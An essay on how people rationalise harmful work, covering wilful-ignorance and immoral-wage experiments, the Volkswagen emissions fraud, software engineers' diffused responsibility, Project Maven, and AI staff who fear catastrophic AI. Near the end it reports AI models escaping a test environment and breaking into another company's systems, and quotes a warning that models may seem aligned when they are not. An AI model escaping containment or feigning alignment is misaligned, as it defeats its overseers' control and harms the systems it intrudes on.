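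### Choosing not to find out

Someone with a stake may not need to interpret the evidence if she can avoid seeing it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment on this. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. One option also gives a stranger $1 and the other gives the stranger $5, but the participant doesn't know which is which. She can find out for free by clicking a button. If she clicks, she may learn that her extra dollar would cost the stranger $4. She can also take the $6 without clicking and hope that option A is better for the stranger too.

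Participants behaved significantly less generously when they could choose not to learn the consequences than when the experimenters told them. About 44% chose not to find out, according to IFLScience's *40 percent of people willingly choose ignorance*. Researchers call this *wilful ignorance*.

The finding has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of experiments with this design, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received the information.

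Knowing the consequences changed what people did, so at least some of those who skip the button must care about them, though others may be in a hurry or indifferent. The meta-analysis also found signs that people avoid the information to keep a good opinion of themselves while acting selfishly. Sorting occurs even here, as those who choose to look seem to care more to begin with. Shaul Shalvi, a co-author, told IFLScience that they were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who received the information without asking.

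Wilful ignorance is harder to challenge than a bad reason. If Marta never asks which police forces have bought her system, she has no false belief about them for her friends to correct, and she can honestly say that she doesn't know of any journalist it has harmed. To find out, she would have to ask a manager, who might wonder why she wanted to know.

### Higher wages in industries with a bad name

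The evidence for sorting comes mainly from *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024). The idea dates back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith suggested that opera singers earned so much partly because people looked down on their profession, and that their pay would fall if the prejudice went away.

Schneider and colleagues turn this into a simple model, in which a worker accepts a job if

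w − c − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of her effort, I is how immoral people consider the job, θ is how much she minds doing immoral work, and u is what she could get elsewhere. Suppose c is 5 and u is 25. Everyone will take a neutral job (I = 0) at a wage of 30. If I is 2, someone with a θ of 1 wants 32, while someone with a θ of 10 wants 50.

An employer that needs only a few people can hire those who hardly mind immoral work and pay them 32. If it needs more, it may have to pay everyone 50, so the workers who would have settled for 32 get an extra 18 because other people object to the work. The model therefore predicts that immoral work pays more if enough people object to it, and that those who mind least end up doing it.

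To test the prediction about pay, the three economists compared wages in the Swiss Labour Force Survey from 2010 to 2016 with ratings of how immoral people thought each industry was. Before looking at any wages, they picked 20 industries, including six they expected people to consider immoral: gambling, banking, lending, tobacco manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and weapons manufacturing. In case they had unconsciously picked industries that suited their theory, they also asked research assistants who didn't know the research question to choose 50. The industries the assistants listed as immoral included weapons, tobacco, lending and meat processing.

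The table shows how much higher hourly wages were for each standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality, after adjusting for factors such as workers' age and experience, whether they managed others, and industry size.

| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Extra hourly pay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economists | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Research assistants | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
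| Research assistants | 303 people, broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

These estimates amount to an extra 3 to 6 francs an hour for someone earning 40. The two lower estimates are more reliable because the people who chose the industries had no theory to defend.

These are only correlations. Banks may pay well because the work is stressful or the profits are large, and the survey can't measure everything that makes a job unpleasant. People may also think worse of banking because bankers earn so much. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Schneider and colleagues note that tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes it harder to recruit. They also cite a finding by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2026), that firms with better environmental ratings pay less for the same occupation.

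### A labour market in the laboratory

Schneider and colleagues tested whether immorality itself raises wages by setting up a labour market in which they could change only the morality of a job. They recruited 240 participants in Zurich in 2017. Each first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, but a lie could cost another participant money and reduce a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. The experimenters put the 66 people who lied for gain in one group and everyone else in another.

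Participants then competed for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. The work was advising a client who had to pick one of ten options without knowing what they did. Nine options each paid the client a franc and funded treatment for one child. The tenth paid the client nothing and took away one child's treatment. In some markets, the adviser's job was to recommend a good option. In the others, it was to recommend the bad one and assure the client in writing that it would save the most children. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

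In each round, participants either named the lowest wage they would accept or stayed out. A computer acted as the employers and hired those who asked for the least. Afterwards, everyone saw the photographs and earnings of those who had worked.

When the advice was honest, nearly everyone offered to work. When it was dishonest, people who had lied in the dice game offered to work in 90.6% of rounds, compared with 61.6% for the others. Those who had lied were also hired more often, in about 76% of rounds compared with 50%. Dishonest advice paid an average of 2.58 francs more than honest advice, for which the wage settled at around 2.90 francs. The gap between the two groups grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who stayed out kept seeing how much the others were earning.

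The experiment gives much better evidence of a causal effect than the Swiss wages do, although the economists had not committed to an analysis in advance. Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered the experiment three years after they had collected the data. They did register their second experiment before running it.

### Jobs that somebody would always fill

Staying out of the dishonest market could do some good, because an employer who hired nobody gave no bad advice. People might therefore have refused because of the impact they expected to have. The second experiment, with 354 participants in 2023, ruled out this explanation. Computerised workers took any of the four jobs that people refused, so the work always went ahead, and q was 1 in the formula for the harm one person adds.

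This time the harmful job was to send Americans a false statement that gun violence was an uncommon cause of death among minors. Workers also had to move 0.6 francs of donations from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against it. Only 11.6% of participants thought it ethical to move money in that direction. A worker could pay 0.2 francs of her own to move 0.4 francs instead, but the computerised workers never chose this option.

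Other participants competed for a beneficial version of the job, which involved sending a true statement and moving money from the National Rifle Association to Everytown. They could pay 0.2 francs to move 0.6 francs instead of 0.4. A third group did a neutral version.

The people who hadn't lied in the dice game offered to work in a very different share of rounds when the job was harmful than when it was beneficial. Someone who cared only about consequences should have found the two jobs equally attractive, because she could improve the outcome by the same amount at the same cost in either. Like Williams's George, she could do more good by taking the harmful job than by leaving it to somebody worse.

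| Job | People who had lied for gain | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest advice (2017) | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Harmful gun job (2023) | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Beneficial gun job (2023) | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Neutral gun job (2023) | 97.1% | 98.0% |

When the more honest participants did apply for the harmful job, they asked for 1.98 francs on average, while the others asked for 1.13. The harmful job paid about 0.55 francs more than the beneficial one over the whole experiment. The gap was smaller in the last five rounds, but the harmful job still paid 1.59 times as much.

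Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid immoral work mainly because they don't want to be involved in it. Their motive could be conscience or concern for their reputation. Everyone's photograph was on display, so reputation may have played a part, although participants in such sessions rarely recognise one another. One person refused to take part and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this wouldn't change the donations.

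A participant who thought 0.4 francs was too little to worry about would have had no reason to treat the two jobs differently, unless something other than the consequences bothered her.

Most people were less strict than George. Even the more honest participants offered to do the harmful job in about four rounds out of five. Many of them may have accepted the replacement excuse, as most traders in Ziegler and colleagues' unrestricted market seem to have done. Whether participants counted as honest also depended on the test, and a person who is careless about one harm may well refuse to take part in another. In the first experiment, 27.5% of participants lied for gain when this could deprive a child of treatment, while in the second, 53.7% did so when it could move money between two American lobby groups.

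### Doing good from inside

Schneider and colleagues found that workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the beneficial job paid to increase the benefit about 17% of the time. They had expected workers in the harmful job to do less, because if the people who mind harm least take such jobs, they should also do the least to limit it.

The researchers offer three explanations, all proposed after they saw the results. The harmful job paid better, so its workers could more easily afford to be generous. Adjusting for wages cut the difference from 17.2 to 9.9 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. Workers in the harmful job might also have wanted to make up for taking a job they felt bad about. Those in the beneficial job might have felt they had already done enough good. The experiment couldn't test these last two explanations.

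The result gives some support to people who say they can do good from inside a harmful organisation. People who take such jobs may still care about the harm, as Bethe always did.

But on average the workers did only about 11% less harm than computerised workers would have done, because they chose the smaller transfer about a third of the time and it reduced the harm of a job by a third. All the false statements were still made.

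Who took the job also mattered. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs combined, people who hadn't lied in the dice game paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had. So the people most likely to do good in the job were also the most likely to turn it down. This supports the older chemist's warning to George that his replacement would be worse. It also means that someone who uses that argument ought to be unusually willing to give things up once she is in the job, and she can check whether she is.

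Reducing the harm was easier in the laboratory than it would be at most employers. Participants knew exactly how to do it and what it would cost, nobody else could see who had done it, and they met no objection. If Marta persuades the review board to turn down a customer, her company loses a sale and her manager will know she was responsible.

### How far the evidence reaches

Both explanations can be true. Someone could join a company because she objects to its work less than most people do, and then object even less after working there.

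Before their laboratory sessions, and before morality had been mentioned, participants in the 2017 experiment also rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies in Switzerland. Those who later lied in the dice game were more willing than the others to work in industries and firms that other people considered immoral, but there was little sign of a difference for neutral ones. Very few participants can have spent years working in weapons or tobacco, so such jobs are unlikely to have shaped their answers. But the jobs they rated were hypothetical, and some participants may change their minds if offered a real one.

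The study measured how much people mind doing something wrong, but sorting can also depend on whether they think a particular industry is wrong, which it didn't measure. The Livermore scientists who believed in deterrence may have been as scrupulous as anyone else, and a dice game wouldn't reveal that belief. To tell whether a job had changed people's beliefs, researchers would have to question applicants before the employer chose among them and then, a few years later, compare those it hired with those it narrowly rejected.

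Another limitation is that people in Switzerland were judging tobacco, weapons, gambling, finance and meat, not research laboratories. Many research jobs offer a fascinating problem or the respect of famous colleagues, as Ted Taylor's did, which could make up for a bad reputation without extra pay. Hourly wages also exclude company shares, which can be worth a great deal to employees of AI companies.

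The wage premium also depends on what the public thinks of a job, regardless of the harm it does. Few outsiders had heard of the bird flu experiments before 2011, so employers didn't have to pay virologists extra to accept a stigma. If critics make an industry's work look shameful, its employers may have to pay more, which could slow them down. But the people who leave or never apply will tend to be those who would have objected from inside the industry.

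## Software engineers and distance from the harm, 2006 to 2026

Someone who would never apply to an arms company may still write code that an arms company uses. Most software engineers build one part of a system, hand it to another team or a customer, and never meet the people it affects. They can then say, often truthfully, that the harm happens somewhere else. Some find this convenient to believe. Others tried to prevent the harm and were overruled, so they were constrained rather than rationalising.

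### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

In 2006 engineers at Volkswagen were developing a diesel engine for the American market. They found that it couldn't meet the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at the cost and performance the company wanted. So they designed software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. By the time Volkswagen admitted the fraud in September 2015, about 11 million cars had the software.

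Researchers at MIT estimated in 2017 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen diesel cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Nobody can say which deaths those are, because they look like any other deaths from heart or lung disease.

*Beyond “bad apples” and “crooked executives”*, an essay from the German business school ESMT Berlin, collects some of the justifications. Volkswagen's decision makers allegedly argued that all carmakers cheated, so the company had to take shortcuts to compete. This was partly true, since Fiat Chrysler's American company later pleaded guilty over its own diesel emissions, but cheating by rivals didn't reduce the pollution from Volkswagen's cars.

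The essay suggests that the engine's developers could also point to climate change, because an efficient diesel emits less carbon dioxide than a less efficient petrol car. That is a reasonable argument for selling diesels, but Volkswagen could have sold them with better, more expensive pollution controls, and it needed the software only to hide how much the cars emitted with cheaper ones.

Matthias Müller, who became Volkswagen's chief executive after its emissions fraud came out, told an American radio interviewer that the fraud was "a technical problem". He said that the company had misinterpreted American law, and that he couldn't understand why anyone called the problem ethical.

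ESMT Berlin argues that teamwork and the division of labour make it easy for employees to spread responsibility until nobody feels much of it. That could explain why someone who tuned the fuel injection or sold the cars never asked about the test results. It is less convincing for the people who worked on the software itself, because some of them knew what it was for. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected in the autumn of 2006, with their supervisors' support. A more senior manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

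### How each developer can point to someone else

Most software that critics object to is legal, so nobody has to hide its purpose from a regulator. Its developers may still know little about what it ultimately does, because they build it from self-contained parts that a programmer can use without understanding how they work inside. This practice, called *modularity*, is good engineering, and large programs would be almost impossible to write without it.

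Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but nearly always thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

Engineers' views of who was responsible for harm depended on their own role. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to the maker of a machine that makes pipe. Somebody else had bought the machine and turned the pipe into gun barrels, and he didn't see how he could stop that, "because I didn't make the gun". Another engineer assembled demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had written it, or for biased translations, because the client who deployed the service would be finally responsible.

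The pipe-maker has a point, because the maker of a tool with thousands of uses has little control over any one of them. The interviewees generally believed that makers have more control as their software gets closer to a particular use. If so, the people nearest to the customer should feel the most responsible. But a technical lead whose company built virtual-reality software for defence clients said that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers dealt with the users. He was glad that the company was working to keep him out of customer conversations.

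The same man's product ran on Facebook's headsets, and he worried a good deal about depending on a supplier he didn't trust. He also said his company would always check who its customers were. He could think about both supplier and customers when the company's reputation was at risk, which makes his failure to see the harm look more like a choice.

Others may not be rationalising. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts, not making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to them. Participants in the experiments on wilful ignorance could click a button to learn the consequences, but a developer in a company like his may have no easy way to find out, and nobody may ever have suggested that he should want one. One interviewee explained that he had no time in his working week to think about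 responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

One interviewee found it hard when friends outside work heard that he worked in AI and asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. He wondered how far he was involved, but admitted, "You can't say it's not true because it is true". This suggests that at least some developers could connect their work to the harm as soon as somebody outside the company expected them to.

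Twenty-seven interviews, some arranged through existing contacts, can't establish how common these attitudes are. But *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which looks at whole supply chains, describes a similar problem, a "nobody's fault" environment in which every participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Some of that blame may be correct, but the harm still goes unrepaired.

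### Engineers who objected and lost

Some software engineers do notice harm. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern was military use, which 17 people raised, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

One engineer's client was checking which homes could get flood insurance and wanted software that rounded off the homes' map coordinates. The engineer realised the rounding would wrongly deny some people insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, so he suggested a third answer, "maybe", for homes close to the boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager told him off for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

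Another engineer's boss wanted an app to track where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His manager agreed that monitoring their movements was wrong, but said the fix was too much work.

The engineers tended to succeed when their concern suited the employer. When one found an error in a safety simulation for cranes, the company investigated eagerly because of several recent, well-publicised crane accidents. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the whole business but saw no point in saying so, because he would have been asking the founders to close it.

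These people recognised the harm and said so instead of rationalising it, and some of them suffered for it. Others kept quiet because they had families to support, or because they were on work visas and would have to leave the country if they lost their job and couldn't quickly find another. People in that position may know exactly what is wrong with their work.

Even so, a real constraint can become an excuse. The engineer from the payday lender said that people with dependants or medical problems can talk themselves into believing "I don't really have a choice". One way to tell the difference is to see whether people act differently once the constraint is gone. Another interviewee's need for money had evidently been holding him back, because he said it was easier to act on his concern once life insurance money from his father's death meant he no longer needed the salary.

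Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their results can't show how many engineers object to their work. People also tend to remember themselves as braver and less powerful than they were. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023) concluded from interviews with 40 developers that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

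Regret seems to be common among developers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project they worked on at their current company. They were still working there, as Bethe kept working on the hydrogen bomb, but it is unclear from this figure whether they had tried to change anything.

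### Learning what counts as engineering

Engineers may learn to see harm as someone else's concern before they start their first job. The sociologist Erin Cech, who had also studied electrical engineering, tested this in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She followed students who entered engineering programmes at four colleges in the north-eastern United States in 2003. They answered questions every spring and again 18 months after graduating, according to *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), a press release from her university. The questions included how important they considered professional and ethical responsibilities, improving society and helping people in need.

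The students left college less concerned about public welfare than when they arrived. Among those who took engineering jobs, the concern didn't come back, according to a summary of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*.

Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014)*, puts the number of students at 326 and quotes Cech's explanation. Cech thought engineering education taught three attitudes: that "non-technical" concerns are irrelevant to real engineering, that social skills are worth less than technical ones, and that existing social structures are fair. A student who absorbs the first doesn't need an excuse for ignoring the public, because she no longer sees the public as part of the problem she has to solve.

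Unlike the study of prison execution teams, Cech's study surveyed the same people repeatedly, so differences in who chooses engineering can't explain the change. But all of them were training to be engineers, and students in other subjects may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. The participants attended only four colleges and started more than twenty years ago, before many computing courses added ethics teaching.

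*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study. "RAI" stands for responsible AI, the checks for unfairness and other harms that many organisations now ask their staff to make. In 2023 the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that was trying hard to introduce such checks. It had templates, training and a team of helpful specialists, but most of the data scientists took little notice. One skipped the sections on fairness and filled in only what she needed for her immediate task. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

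Nahar and colleagues suspected that the data scientists associated responsible AI with news stories about race and gender, and so assumed that a project involving neither was safe. To test a remedy, they asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects. Everyone did a first task without help. For a second task, some read ordinary AI-written examples of harm, and others read stories designed to be surprising, severe and specific to their project. On average, those who read the ordinary examples spent 8.3 minutes on the second task and found 0.31 new categories of harm, while those who read the stories spent 16.6 minutes and found 1.38.

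Only two of the 29 had openly dismissed responsible AI at the start. One worked on software that generates code and thought it had very little potential to harm society. He found the first stories implausible, then conceded that such a tool could work worse for programmers who didn't write in English.

Many of these people seem to have overlooked the harm because nobody had described it in terms of their own work. If they had been strongly motivated to deny it, a few invented stories should have had less effect. But admitting a harm in this study had no consequences for them, since nobody asked them to delay a product or give up a bonus. The researchers also measured how long people thought and what they listed, not what they later built. Of the 25 participants who received a follow-up survey two months later, only nine replied.

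### What job-seeking students said

Abdalla and colleagues questioned people at an earlier stage, when they were deciding where to work. Respondents ranked pay first and ethics last. Most of the other results exclude 39 of the 129 respondents because they were in the first three years of their degrees. Of the remaining 90, 70% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

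The survey asked respondents how concerned they would be if their labour served military purposes, invaded people's privacy, or did one of three other kinds of harm, and let them explain their answers. The most common type of explanation, given by 18% of respondents, was what the researchers classified as moral disengagement. On privacy, one student wrote, "I don't have anything to hide". The researchers classified what respondents wrote but did not check whether each explanation was false. The 18% also leaves out some respondents who put ethics second. Among those who said that learning about a company's conduct wouldn't change their decision, about a fifth openly put its prestige and salary first.

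When survey respondents were shown a conflict between their concerns and their applications, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply to the company. The questionnaire's design may explain part of this apparently large gap between values and conduct. Of the four answers, only "strong concern" meant refusing to apply to the company. Respondents who chose "slight concern" or "concern" had said they would avoid certain teams but still apply to others, so applying to Amazon was consistent with their answers.

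Some respondents also hadn't known about the conflict. In 27 of the 72 answers about awareness, respondents said the company's practices were new to them, so they can't have rationalised those practices when they applied. The numbers are also small, with 12 to 17 answers for each issue, and Abdalla and colleagues don't give the number of people behind the 55%.

Some of the explanations were about survival. One respondent said they would take an internship from Satan to avoid becoming homeless. Canadians were more likely to describe desperation for any job, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 was 14.5% at the time. Someone who needs rent money and has only one offer has a good reason to accept it, but need is a weaker explanation for preferring the best-paid job. Several respondents who were worried about privacy said that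 the big companies' pay and reputation mattered more to them.

One student used the stronger version of the replacement excuse, claiming that the company would otherwise hire a cheaper worker from India and produce something "infinitely worse". The student gave no evidence for this.

Respondents also guessed what most job-seeking computing graduates thought. While 30% said they were concerned or strongly concerned about military work, respondents estimated that only 17% of the field would say so. For privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, and the estimate was 1%. Like the traders who cancelled donations, students can see what their peers do but not what doubts they have.

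The comparison treats the respondents as typical of their field, but people who volunteer for an unpaid survey are often more socially engaged than those who don't. The field may therefore care less than the respondents did, and the respondents' guesses may have been more accurate than they look.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

If engineers underestimate how many colleagues share their concerns, an open letter can correct the mistake, because everyone can count the signatures. Google employees wrote one in 2018 about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project started in 2017 that used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, but many employees found out only in early 2018.

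Google said its software flagged images for humans to review and was for "non-offensive uses". This resembled the pipe-maker's argument, since other people would decide what to do with the results. More than 3,000 employees rejected that argument in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". About a dozen people resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive military contracts.

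In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out the following year. It also published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The engineers in Widder and colleagues' study mostly objected alone, and their managers could overrule or replace them one at a time. Google couldn't easily do that with thousands of people when its competitors were eager to hire them. But the refusal didn't stop Project Maven. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on the work, and the American military later used the system to help choose targets for air strikes. A Google engineer who predicted that somebody else would do the work would have been right, though nobody can know whether Google's help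 would have made the system better or ready sooner.

Google's management later became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles and promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change by writing that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security.

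Their argument may be sound, since someone who believes that democracies need good weapons can reasonably want the best engineers to build them. But the competition with China wasn't new in 2025, and Google also stood to gain from military contracts, so the argument needs to be checked for self-interest, just as a well-paid engineer's would. It also supports some weapons much better than others, while the old promise had excluded them all.

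The employees who signed the 2018 letter asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google made a narrower promise, which it could withdraw without their agreement, and it did so less than seven years later.

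## AI developers who think AI may be catastrophic, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, the Google researcher Geoffrey Hinton explained why he worked on a technology that he expected governments to abuse. He had spent decades developing neural networks, the programs behind today's AI. After a conference at the Royal Society in London, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

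Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, aged 75, and told Cade Metz of The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. When people used to ask how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. He had since stopped saying this, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

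Hinton was unusually frank both times. In 2015 he gave his motive instead of the respectable arguments. In 2023 he called his reason an excuse and said he used it for comfort. The 2023 remark was about work he had already done, so it doesn't show that the excuse influenced him at the time.

Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work may still be true, though it fits some of his work better than the rest. When he took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, few researchers believed in them, so hardly anyone was waiting to take his place. By 2012, when he and two students built a network that could identify objects in photographs, cheap processors and large collections of data had made this much easier, and somebody else would probably have done it soon. But even a delay of a few years might have been valuable, because it would have given companies more time to study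 these systems. Hinton told Metz that companies shouldn't make them any bigger until they know whether they can control them.

Geoffrey Hinton had acted on a moral objection in the 1980s, when he left an American university for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon. In 2015, however, he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and a danger half a century away is easier to live with. He gave up that forecast after seeing what the large language models of 2022 could do, and he resigned from Google the following spring so he could speak freely.

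### The case for joining a leading AI company

People who join a leading AI company in 2026 can't plausibly believe that the danger is fifty years away, and many don't claim to. Their main argument for joining is that somebody will build very powerful AI, so it should be somebody careful. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, made a version of this argument to The New Yorker in 2015. He was happy that DeepMind was among the companies most likely to succeed, because its people recognised that there were problems. When Google bought DeepMind, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use their work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee it.

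Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety for market share. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and by 2026 he was working at Anthropic. The argument seems to rule out some employers, which an excuse for working in AI wouldn't need to do.

The argument works only if the careful company stays near the front. If it falls behind, its restraint protects nobody, because other companies will build the most dangerous models. It therefore has to train powerful models, sell them and raise money, much as a careless company would. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart by how fast they build.

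Another argument is that safety researchers need the strongest models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Since then, models have become good at noticing when someone is testing them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warned in September that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", where "aligned" means sharing their developers' intentions. Researchers need access to a model to investigate whether this is happening in it.

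Access to the models is a good reason for a safety researcher to take a job at an AI company, but a much weaker one for an engineer whose work makes the models more capable. The reason also depends on company policy, since the companies could give outside researchers access without employing them.

Insiders may also influence the rules, as Hans Bethe did when he helped design a system for verifying a nuclear test ban. Workers in Schneider and colleagues' laboratory labour market reduced the harm of a bad job only slightly. But if the harm is human extinction, even a very slight reduction would justify devoting a career to it.

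### What the critics reply

Every company can argue that it should build powerful AI first because it is more careful than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that they believed no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Wright describes AI leaders making the same argument about countries, saying that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), China surely will.

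If the staff of four companies each think their own company is the most careful, at least three of the four groups are wrong. The fourth may be right, but all of them have a stake in the answer, and in the experiments on the Texas lawsuit a stake of a few dollars was enough to bias people's estimates.

A careful company can also make its competitors hurry. Hinton told Metz that Google had been a "proper steward" of AI until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, after which Google raced to release the same kind of technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too keen on winning customers, but the two companies now compete fiercely for customers. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have felt less pressure to move fast, but also less pressure to take safety seriously.

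Safeguards that insiders negotiate may not last, either. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, obtained the promise about espionage and defence when he sold the company to Google. In 2025 he publicly defended Google's decision to drop its own promise not to build AI for weapons.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after reports that it might be worth nearly $2 trillion. An employee with a large holding also has a financial reason to hope that her company is the careful one. Outsiders should therefore want evidence from people who own no shares.

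The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, questions whether competition requires the dangerous work. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a model for the next step and then carry it out. He worries about those that have hacking tools and few safety checks, and run for days without supervision. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". If he is right, neither competition nor profit can excuse the work, and Newport suspects the real motive is a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

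Newport gives no figures for the revenue. The companies also ran some of these agents to find out whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, which they arguably need to know before releasing the models. And customers will pay for agents that can work alone for a long time, so it may be hard to develop profitable agents without also improving dangerous ones. Newport also doubts that such agents could become superintelligent, because he thinks the underlying models are too limited. That view was harder to maintain by late November, when an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But his main argument doesn't depend on this doubt. If a company could drop some dangerous work without losing ground, it can't justify continuing that work by saying its rivals would overtake it.

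### The letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week after OpenAI did. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter to the US government. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September.

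The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't say when anybody should use these tools. Some news reports, such as ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the letter sound stronger than it was.

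Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the companies must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

Signing the 2026 statement was fairly safe. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so a junior researcher who signed was agreeing with senior management, whereas the Google employees who wrote about Project Maven in 2018 were opposing theirs. A low-risk signature can still be useful. Schulman said he signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Like the Maven letter, it also let employees see how many of their colleagues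 agreed.

The biologists of 1974 gave up more, because they paused some of their experiments, while the AI employees kept working and asked for the means to stop. But the AI employees had a harder problem in at least one respect. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a hydrogen bomb test, whereas Hinton told Metz that there is no way to know whether a company or a country is continuing AI work in secret. If he is right, the tools the signatories asked for do not exist.

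### Coxon resigns and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced in a series of posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He said they were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts within days.

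AI companies have often talked about the dangers of their products, and sceptics suspect them of doing so to make the products sound all-powerful. Coxon insisted that the fear was not a "marketing stunt". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees owned no shares until they had stayed for six, so he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He did still own shares in OpenAI, but he was calling for both companies to be reined in, which was unlikely to raise their share price. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

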